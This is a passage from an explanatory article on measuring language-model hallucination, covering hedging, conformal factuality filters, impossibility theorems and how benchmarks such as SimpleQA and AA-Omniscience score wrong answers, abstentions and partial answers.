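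Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if in a different sense from people. For each of 13 models, they measured average confidence when the model used a given phrase, such as "I think", on 11 sets of questions. Predictions of GPT-5's confidence from the phrase were off by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on other sets. Most models ranked phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A grader who always reads "probably" as 70 percent will therefore misjudge the model's confidence.

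Hedges that models produce without prompting carry even less information. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 75 percent of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent, and the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a question lacked a key detail, only 6 percent of the answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption about it. Sadi and colleagues had asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

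### How readers respond to hedges

A hedged error is harmless only if readers notice the hedge and act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI system that hedged exactly when it was wrong. They accepted 34 percent of its errors, compared with 59 percent when it didn't hedge, and accepted right answers about as often in both cases. A grader who exempts every hedged claim would miss the errors that people still accepted, while one who ignores hedges would give no credit for the errors that people avoided.

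No real system can place hedges so accurately. When the system in the same experiment hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct answers. People accepted 41 percent of the errors it hedged, compared with 57 percent without hedges, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 29 hedged errors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

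*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's accuracy, and found larger effects. When the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the accuracy of all three models tested, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models' own.

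## Partial answers

A model can avoid a doubtful claim by saying less, instead of making the claim with a hedge. If asked when the woman born on 12 October has her birthday, it might reply "in the autumn", list several possible dates, or write a paragraph about her that omits the birthday. Each kind of partial answer has its own definition of error, and these definitions differ on whether an empty reply counts as an error.

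| Partial answer | What counts as an error | An empty reply | A reply that can't be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaguer statement | The statement is false | Never wrong | "On some day of the year" |
| A set of candidates | The right answer is not in the set | Always wrong | All 365 dates |
| A long answer with claims removed | Any remaining claim is false | Never wrong | The empty reply |

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, pair each statement with the set of all statements that imply it. For the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, "in Kentucky" corresponds to the set of all places in Kentucky, which includes the right answer, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville. A statement is true if and only if its set contains the right answer, and a vaguer statement has a larger set. Saying nothing therefore corresponds to the set of all possible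 answers, while an empty list corresponds to the empty set.

If every true statement is acceptable, a model that always replies "on some day of the year" when asked for a date never errs, so it is a counterexample to the same theorems as a model that always abstains. The diagonal theorem holds again if each reply must rule out at least one possible answer. However many candidates the model lists, the construction picks an omitted answer as the right one, so the reply is wrong.

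Vague but true answers also have the same effect as abstentions in the bound by Kalai and colleagues. In the example with 1,000 birthdays, suppose the model outputs "on some day of the year" for each of the 200 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. Its error rate falls to zero, but δ rises to 0.2, because a fifth of its output now consists of a few statements that never appear in the training text.

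More informative partial answers do little to reduce errors on arbitrary facts. A model that knows nothing about a birthday and names a month at random is wrong 11 times in 12. To be wrong at most 5 percent of the time, it must list 347 of the 365 dates, which rules out only 18. Allowing partial answers therefore turns the minimum error rate into a limit on how informative the model's answers can be.

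### Marks for less detail

A model that is unlikely to get the exact answer right may still be able to give a vaguer one that is correct, and a grader can award partial credit for it. Suppose a question asks when an event happened. The correct date earns 1 point, the month 0.6 and the season 0.3, while any false reply loses L points and an abstention scores zero. If a model has a 50 percent chance of being right about the date, 80 percent about the month and 96 percent about the season, its expected scores are 0.5 − 0.5L for the date, 0.48 − 0.2L for the month and 0.288 − 0.04L for the season.

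| Reply | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date | **0.50** | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| The month | 0.48 | **0.28** | −0.12 | −1.32 |
| The season | 0.29 | 0.25 | **0.17** | −0.07 |
| "I don't know" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.00** |

This extends Chow's rule from two choices to four. As the penalty for errors rises, the best reply changes from the date to the month, then to the season, and finally to abstention. If the grader accepted only the exact date, the model would abstain at L = 3, although it would almost certainly name the season correctly if asked.

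How much credit a partial answer should get depends on what the answer is for. Knowing only the month may be nearly as useful as knowing the exact date to someone choosing a month for a party, but it's no use for printing an invitation.

### Conformal factuality

For long answers, Mohri and Hashimoto use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses graded examples to set a cut-off so that a stated share of new cases will succeed. Their method, conformal factuality, works on the output of any language model.

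1. Split each answer into claims that someone can check separately.
2. Score each claim for confidence. One method has the model answer the question five more times and counts how many of those answers contain the claim.
3. Take n held-out questions and grade every claim in the model's answers. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. Put these n scores in ascending order. The cut-off is the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of failure.
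5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

With probability at least 1 − α, everything left in a new answer is true.

Suppose there are nine graded answers, and the highest-scoring false claims in them score 0, 0, 22, 35, 41, 48, 56, 63 and 88, where 0 means that the answer had no false claim. A new answer about the woman makes five claims:

- she was a botanist (95)
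- she taught in Leiden (81)
- she was born in 1921 (70)
- she wrote a guide to mosses (59)
- her birthday was 3 July (30)

| Target, 1 − α | Position k | Cut-off | Claims that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 63 | Botanist, Leiden, 1921 |
| 90% | 9 | 88 | Botanist |
| 95% | 10 | None high enough | None |

The guarantee follows from ranking all ten answers by the score of their highest-scoring false claim, from lowest to highest. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine graded ones, its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places. At the 80 percent target, a false claim survives only if the new answer ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10. This is an average over questions, so the filter can do worse on some kinds of question than on others.

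At the 95 percent target, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method must delete everything. It needs at least 19 graded answers before it can keep anything. The proof still holds, because an empty reply counts as correct.

If no two recorded scores are equal, the chance of success also exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 graded answers and a target of 90 percent, it lies between 90 and 91 percent. A filter set to 90 percent will therefore let a false claim through in about one reply in ten. A reply with one false claim in twenty counts as a failure, as does one that is entirely false. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried guaranteeing only that a set share of the remaining claims was true, but the gain was small.

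They tested the method on GPT-4, grading 50 answers by hand for each of three sets of questions. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from under a third to about 80 percent, but the method removed about half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into a search engine, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the method removed about a tenth of the claims.

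A reader can't always tell that something is missing from a partial answer. When GPT-4 wrote about John Estes, it listed four men with that name, including a blues guitarist and a politician. The filtered reply described only the guitarist and gave no sign that there were others.

### What the filter leaves

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that existing filters removed too much text to be practical, partly because the confidence scores were only weakly related to the truth. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter set to 90 percent deleted almost the whole reply. On medical questions, a learned combination of four scores raised the average share of claims kept at the 90 percent setting from 24 to 39 percent.

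They also let the target vary with the question, aiming to keep at least 70 percent of the claims. For the shingles question, the target dropped to 63 percent and nearly all of the reply remained. The reader then gets an almost complete answer with a 63 percent chance that nothing in it is false, which is again a hedged answer rather than a partial one.

The standard measure of success does not reflect this loss of text, because it counts an empty reply as factual. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, and they treat an empty reply as a failure if the model had a reference text that contained the answer. They report how many replies keep at least one claim, and how many of those contain no false claim. A reply such as "the shingles vaccine is a vaccine" would pass both tests, so they also check whether the reply contains enough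 correct information to work out the answer.

At high targets, the filtered replies were often of little use. The guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the graded ones or when the researchers added distracting material. Filtering can only delete text, so it could not repair an answer that lacked the necessary facts.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much of the apparent reliability comes from empty replies. Their systems search Wikipedia up to three times before answering, and a claim passes only if a language model judges it supported. The overall success rate splits into two parts:

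success rate = share of empty replies + share of non-empty replies in which every claim is supported

At a target of 95 percent, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 97.2 percent of questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. Of every 100 replies, about 89 were empty, 8 were fully supported and 3 contained an unsupported claim. Empty replies counted as successes, so the filter exceeded its target even though more than a fifth of the non-empty replies were flawed.

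A stricter target did not always make GPT-4o-mini's remaining replies more reliable on two other sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty | Fully supported, of those | TriviaQA: non-empty | Fully supported, of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

The filter removed flawed replies faster than sound ones on TriviaQA, but at nearly the same rate on Natural Questions. The score probably explains some of this, because it measures how close a claim is in meaning to a retrieved passage, and "born on 3 July" scores high against a passage that says "born on 12 October". Chen and colleagues had better results with small models trained to judge whether a text implies a claim. These models matched or outperformed the confidence scores of large language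 models with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The percentages for Natural Questions are rough because each test used only 30 questions to set the cut-off and 30 to check it. At the 95 percent target, only about three replies per test had any text left. With 30 graded answers, that target also sets the cut-off at the highest-scoring false claim among them, so one confident error can remove all the text from most replies.

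A newer model did not remove the trade-off. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, which decided whether to search again. On Natural Questions at the 95 percent target, 17 percent of its replies had any text left after filtering. Of those, 89 percent were fully supported, compared with 65 percent of all replies before filtering. Per 100 questions, the filter cut the number of flawed replies from about 35 to 2 and the number of fully supported ones from about 65 to 15. Even if a shortened reply is worth as much as a complete one, the filter is a net gain only when a flawed reply does at least one and a half times as much harm as a fully supported reply does good.

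### Precision, recall and trivial truths

Conformal factuality controls the chance that a reply contains no false claims. Other measures of long answers count claims individually. Precision is the share of a reply's claims that are true. Recall is the number of true claims divided by the number of facts the grader wants, capped at 100 percent.

Suppose a grader wants 20 facts about the woman. One model writes a biography with 16 of them and four false claims. A second makes only two claims, both correct. A third copies the first biography and adds 20 trivial truths, such as "she was a person" and "she was born on some day of the year".

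| Reply | True | False | Precision | Recall if any true claim counts | Recall if only the 20 facts count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two facts | 2 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Padded biography | 36 | 4 | 90% | 100% | 80% |

Precision alone ranks the two-fact reply first and the padded biography above the original, although the padded version repeats every false claim in the original. Requiring a certain number of true claims penalises the short reply but rewards the padding even more. A grader can prevent this by listing in advance the facts an answer should contain, which is hard for an open question.

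Even with such a list, padding raises the score if the grader combines precision (P) and recall (R), usually as their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). This mean is 80 percent for the original biography and 85 percent for the padded one, because precision still counts the trivial claims. Rehman and Yeh use labels that would prevent this, since one of them is "irrelevant" and they treat irrelevant claims as unsupported. If the grader applied that label to all 20 additions, the padded biography's precision would fall to 40 percent.

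Chen and colleagues also report the share of true claims that survive filtering. This resembles recall, but it compares the filtered reply with the original one, so a model that originally mentioned only two facts could score 100 percent.

### A theorem that counts omissions as errors

Michał Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* defines "hallucination cost" as the distance between what a reply asserts and the complete relevant truth. Both false claims and missing facts raise this cost.

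In the paper's main example, a user asks about the outcome of negotiations between countries A and B. The model has two relevant facts, that talks took place and that A wanted a trade agreement, but not the outcome. Suppose the complete truth consists of those two facts and the outcome, and each missing fact or false claim adds a penalty of 1.

| Reply | Facts missing | False claims | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
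| Abstention: it has no information about the outcome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fabrication: the talks produced a broad trade agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial answer: they were negotiating a trade agreement, outcome unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By this count, inventing an outcome is better than abstaining. The paper's fabricated reply also includes the claim that the agreement cut tariffs by 15 percent, and counting that as a second error would make inventing and abstaining equal. The partial answer has the lowest count and states nothing false. Karpowicz objects only that users may find it unsatisfying.

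The theorem treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with its own knowledge and each trying to influence the reply. It asks for four properties:

- **Truthfulness.** Each component does best by reporting what it knows, whatever the others report.
- **Conservation.** The credits and charges that components receive for their contributions add up to zero.
- **Participation.** A component with relevant knowledge never loses by taking part.
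- **Optimality.** The reply is the best available one given the reported knowledge, after subtracting the hallucination cost.

Only the optimality property rules out constant silence, and it does so because omissions count against a reply. If only false claims counted, silence would be optimal whatever the components knew. Constant silence, with all credits and charges set to zero, would then satisfy all four properties, and the theorem would fail.

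The original theorem covered every question that requires several pieces of knowledge on which components differ. The current version covers only "contested" knowledge, which in its main example means a fact that all components share. Karpowicz also notes that the proof never uses participation, so the conflict is among truthfulness, conservation and optimality.

For example, suppose two components know the same fact, and a reply that states it is worth 1 point. To make honest reporting each component's best choice, the mechanism can adjust each one's payment based only on what the other reports. For the accounts to balance, the two adjustments must add up to the value of the reply.

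If neither component reports the fact, the reply is worth 0 and the adjustments must total 0. If only one reports it, the reply is worth 1, so each component's report must raise the other's adjustment by 1. When both report it, the adjustments therefore total 2, but the reply is still worth only 1. If the components knew different facts, the reply would be worth 2, which would equal the total of the adjustments.

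The obstacle in Karpowicz's proof appears when the components agree on a true fact and the best reply states it. The paper's example is a medical question for which several components contain the same warning about a treatment. The user would get the correct warning even though the reply violates the proof's condition that information be conserved.

Two further theorems in the paper concern components that report probabilities. Suppose one component gives the true outcome a probability of 90 percent, another gives it 50 percent, and the model averages them to 70 percent. Under logarithmic loss, the components' average loss is 0.40, while the combined forecast's loss is 0.36. The paper counts this difference as a failure of conservation, although the combined forecast favours the right outcome. In the paper's model of a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, conservation never holds.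 But redrawing the boundaries between components changes the size of the difference without changing the output.

The impossibility depends on conservation, the property a user has least reason to want. Without it, a standard auction rule, which charges each component for its effect on the others, satisfies the other three properties. Conservation is also possible if honesty only has to be each component's best choice on average. Karpowicz intends conservation as a guard against invented content, but acknowledges that no internal quantity can determine whether a reply is true.

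For the valuations Karpowicz checked, the conflict also disappears if a single reply can express all the relevant truth the model can derive. A chatbot that can write several sentences can often give such a reply. In the trade example, it can report the talks and the agreement A wanted, and say that it doesn't know the outcome.

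## How factuality benchmarks score the same answers

A reply that describes the trade talks but gives "I don't know" for their outcome would score well on some benchmarks and badly on others. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the replies. The rule determines what counts as an error, as the acceptable set does in a proof. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so the rule also affects how the finished model behaves.

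TruthfulQA (2021) consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and SimpleQA Verified is Google's cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of them. In FACTS Grounding, also from Google, the model must write a long answer using only a supplied document. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert-level knowledge. AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

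| Benchmark | Wrong answer | Abstention | Hedged answer | Partial answer | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Untruthful | Truthful but uninformative | Open doubt is truthful, though it may be uninformative | Truthful if true, though it may be uninformative | Share truthful, and share both truthful and informative |
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Incorrect | Not attempted | The claim decides the grade | Not attempted, if nothing in it is false | F-score |
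| AA-Omniscience | −1 | 0 | No separate grade | 0, with its own grade | Right minus wrong |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0 | 0 | The claim decides the grade, and stated confidence goes into a separate measure | 0 | Accuracy |
| FACTS Grounding | Fails | Fails, because it doesn't meet the request | No separate grade | Fails if it says too little to meet the request | Share that pass |

In the example of the birthday on 12 October, the reply "I don't know" would be truthful under the first rule, neutral under the third and worthless under the fourth. Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, "probably in March" is wrong because the claim is false, and "probably 12 October" is right. "In the autumn" doesn't contradict the correct date but doesn't give it either, so SimpleQA would count it as not attempted.

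AA-Omniscience has a grade for partial answers, which Jackson and colleagues reserve for replies that are accurate and nearly complete but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. The grader, a language model, determines whether "in the autumn" is close enough to a date.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA without telling them how the benchmark would score their answers. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent of the questions right and 20.8 percent wrong, and left 63.2 percent unanswered. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and left 2.6 percent unanswered.

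If c is the number of right answers, w the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions, accuracy is c/N. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of answers that are right, which simplifies to

F = 2c / (c + w + N)

AA-Omniscience also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered partially.

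| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Error rate per answer | 56.5% | 78.9% | Undefined |
| F-score | 23.4% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Wrong, out of all not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Net score at a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini only on accuracy. Per 100 questions, it gave 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones, or about 12 extra errors for each extra right answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever L is above 4.6/56, or about 0.08. By Chow's rule, a user with a penalty that low would want a model to guess whenever it had more than about a 7.6 percent chance of being right.

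Abstaining on every question scores better than o4-mini at any penalty above 0.27 and better than GPT-5-mini at any penalty above 0.77, so it beats both at a penalty of 1. Neither model is much use for questions this hard unless errors do little harm, which their F-scores of 23 and 21 percent don't show.

The F-score also contains a hidden penalty for errors. Suppose a model answers one more question, with probability p of being right. This adds p to c on average and 1 to the number of answers, c + w, so the F-score rises if p is above c/(c + w + N), which is half the current F-score. GPT-5-mini would gain from any guess with more than a 12 percent chance of being right, while a model with an F-score of 80 percent would need more than a 40 percent chance. The penalty thus depends on the model's current F-score and not on how much harm the error does.

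The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no new errors. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines 20, so its rate is 20/40, or 50 percent. If it then correctly answers ten of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67 percent, because the denominator includes only questions it didn't answer correctly. The rate is useful for measuring how a model responds when it lacks the correct answer, but it can mislead as a count of false statements, especially when the models being compared differ widely in how many questions they answer correctly.

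### Why guessing is optimal under right-or-wrong grading

Accuracy favoured the model that guessed, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this result is not specific to SimpleQA. They consider a question with a finite set of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. A right-or-wrong grader scores every abstention 0 and every other reply 0 or 1, with at least one reply scoring 1. They represent the model's uncertainty about which replies the grader will accept as a probability distribution over possible graders g.

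The expected score of a reply r is the probability that g(r) = 1. Whatever the grader, some reply scores 1, so

sum over all replies r of Pr[g(r) = 1] ≥ Pr[some reply scores 1] = 1

A finite sum that reaches 1 must have at least one term above zero. At least one reply therefore has a positive expected score. Abstentions always score zero, so no abstention can be the best reply.

The advantage of guessing may be tiny, as when a model guesses an unfamiliar birthday, but it is never zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web and finds nothing useful.

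It assumes that some definite reply is acceptable and that abstentions earn no points. These assumptions can fail for questions designed to have no answer. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct choice is "unknown", so a model that says it doesn't know gets full marks.

The theorem also shows less about confident falsehoods than the argument implies. Kalai and colleagues say that right-or-wrong grading makes an overconfident best guess optimal. When the grader ignores hedges, as SimpleQA's does, the test rewards guessing over not answering, but a hedged guess scores the same as a confident one. The incentive to sound certain must therefore come from elsewhere, such as graders who mark hedged answers down.

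### Ten influential evaluations

To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations that appeared on four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of them grade replies as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard, which mostly use multiple-choice questions or compare the reply with a listed answer
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH, which check whether a mathematical answer is equivalent to the right one
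- IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions such as a ban on commas
- SWE-bench, which runs tests on a software repair
- Humanity's Last Exam

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply that contains falsehoods.

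Language models grade several of these tests, and they sometimes accept a long wrong answer, even in mathematics. That makes bluffing more attractive still.

Kalai and colleagues chose a small sample of influential benchmarks. The wider collections behind two of the leaderboards include some tests, such as BBQ, that give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that one excellent hallucination benchmark won't change much if developers mainly want to do well on the other nine, so they want to alter the established tests instead of adding new ones.

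A current index gives abstention only slightly more weight. The company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, and AA-Omniscience appears to be the only one that scores a declined question differently from a failed one. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the index, and the hallucination rate counts for 5 percent. A model that declined every question on it would earn 5 of the 15 points available. By the same formula, GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results would earn 5.4 points and o4-mini's would earn 2.2.

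Penalizing falsehoods more harshly doesn't automatically reward abstention either. In the company's version of a legal benchmark from the software firm Harvey, one material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. A model that abstains also scores zero. Inventing a fact can't raise the score if the checker catches it, but even when a model may not be able to do the task, trying can't score lower than abstaining.

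### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. In some human exams, candidates already know the scoring rule before they decide whether to guess. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

They tested the idea in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, lists GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.) They wanted to see whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise it abstains.

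The table shows scores out of 100 without and with this check. The first two score columns use the same replies, from models that were not told how they would be scored. For the other two, the question stated the scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score at penalty 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, "no penalty" stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
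| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a stated rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who watched only that score would reject it. Subtracting each net score from the accuracy gives the number of errors. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 made 14 errors instead of 44 but lost seven right answers, and Gemini 3 Pro made 9 errors instead of 28 but lost ten. For all four models, the check improved the total score if the penalty for an error was more than about half the credit for a right answer.

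When the question stated the scoring rule, the check helped in every case, including on accuracy. Part of this result follows from the design. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so it couldn't lose accuracy by abstaining. The experiment shows that a stated rule lets a developer switch between the two methods, which is impossible if the test's scoring rule isn't stated.

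Even without the check, all four models scored higher at a penalty of 1 when they were told the rule. Grok 4 improved the most, from 2 to 22, slightly more than it did with the check and no stated rule. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 improved more with the check alone than with the stated rule alone. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 when the question told it to guess, so the ordinary test had understated how many questions it could answer correctly.

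The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of the two smaller models. When told that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini left 1.5 percent of questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, above o4-mini's 20.2 percent, but its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and gained about six right answers, a success rate of roughly 9 percent on the questions it had previously declined. It had been right on 43 percent of the questions it originally chose to answer, so it had tended to decline the ones it was more likely to get wrong.

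The models were much worse at responding to high penalties. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. This test gives a measure of overconfidence that a user can interpret directly, unlike calibration error, which a model can keep low while getting every answer wrong.

### Objections to scoring with penalties

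People who use a chatbot rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still handle ordinary questions badly. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use. But they reply that people guess more in exams than in daily life because they know when they are taking an exam, whereas a model exposed only to accuracy-based tests always answers as if it were taking one. Stating the rule would let a model guess on tests that reward guessing without doing so everywhere else.

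This removes a bad incentive without supplying a good default. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test could leave the penalty unstated and vary it with how serious each question is, so that a model had to judge the stakes. This would require putting a number on each possible harm, which they admit is difficult.

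A second objection is that users may dislike abstention. GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions, and someone who wants an answer may prefer a chatbot that always offers one. Kalai and colleagues didn't study users' reactions, but by their figures, a user in this case would have to accept 12 more wrong answers for each additional right one. That might be reasonable for someone who can recognise the right answer on sight, for example when trying to recall a film title, but it would not be for most other purposes.

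A single penalty can't suit every use. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a lift's capacity limit could be dangerous, while inventing an acronym's expansion does little harm. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for everything, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent. Models are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they aren't told the threshold. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore get different scores because they interpret "confident" differently.

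In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose testing each model at several stated penalties for wrong answers. They argue that the exact values then matter less, because a single model could score best at all of them. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model scores best at high penalties and a bold one at low penalties, and only a model that is always right could score best at every penalty.

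This answer depends on models being able to follow a stated threshold. Moon found that small open models barely responded to one, even when the prompt included the probability that they were right. A score under a stated rule therefore measures both knowing the facts and acting on a number in the prompt. A company that plans to state the stakes in its own prompts needs the combined score, but anyone else would want separate scores for the two abilities.

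All these rules also sort replies into right, wrong and abstained. The preprint calls this a "false trichotomy" because it ignores how bad an error is and how much doubt the model expressed. Kalai and colleagues defend it as an improvement on two categories. Three categories still give no credit for a partial answer such as "in the autumn". AA-Omniscience has a fourth category for partial answers, but gives them the same net score as abstentions.

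### Results in autumn 2026

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at the start of November 2026, the most accurate model did not make the fewest errors. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score (percent right minus percent wrong) of 46, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. It therefore got about 59 percent of all questions right and 5 percent wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

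| Model | Right | Wrong | Error rate per definite answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than roughly half the credit for a right one, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. Unlike the SimpleQA pair, these models are close enough that reasonable users could disagree about which to choose.

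Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. The rate excludes right answers from the denominator, so Argon's wrong answers made up less than 4 percent of all the questions. It was not among the top three on net score, so it must have missed many right answers by declining to answer.

A model that answers few questions correctly can also have a low rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark's original questions, at 1 percent. It declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues point out a similar weakness in the net score. When they published the benchmark in November 2025, a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth of 36. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42 percent of the questions.

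A model that always abstained would no longer rank near the top. The best net score on the original questions rose from 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, in less than a year. Artificial Analysis then removed the questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version are not comparable with the old ones. Most models score lower on the new version.

Throughout that period, the most accurate models were not the most reliable. In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but GPT-5 got about 49 percent of the questions wrong and Grok 4 about 39 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 percent right and 31 percent wrong. In later Artificial Analysis results, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57 percent, but it got about 37 percent wrong and came third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

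Because of how the Index combines the two measures, a model like Fable 5.1 could answer more questions correctly, make no new errors, and still get practically the same total. If it correctly answered one more question in every 100, out of those it now declines, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 69 to 71 percent, because its 22 errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and it would lose about 0.11 points.

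Anthropic's Fable models decline certain scientific questions because of safety policies rather than uncertainty, and testers can have another Claude model answer those questions instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Artificial Analysis used another Claude model this way when it tested Fable 5.1, so the 68 percent figure describes a system of more than one model.

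## What a reliability guarantee promises under each definition

A benchmark score describes how a model did on questions that someone has already graded. A customer who plans to rely on the model needs a promise about future questions, and each definition of error leads to a different one. A developer could sign any of these:

- The system will never give a false answer.
- At most 5 percent of its answers will be wrong.
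- It will answer at most 5 percent of questions wrongly.
- With a probability of 95 percent, every claim that remains in a reply will be true.

Suppose the system receives 1,000 questions and answers 200 of them. For the guarantee about claims, suppose a filter leaves some text in 200 replies and removes all the text from the rest.

| Promise | Failures allowed, on average | As a share of the 200 |
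|---|---|---|
| No false answers | 0 | 0% |
| 5 percent of answers | 10 wrong answers | 5% |
| 5 percent of questions | 50 wrong answers | 25% |
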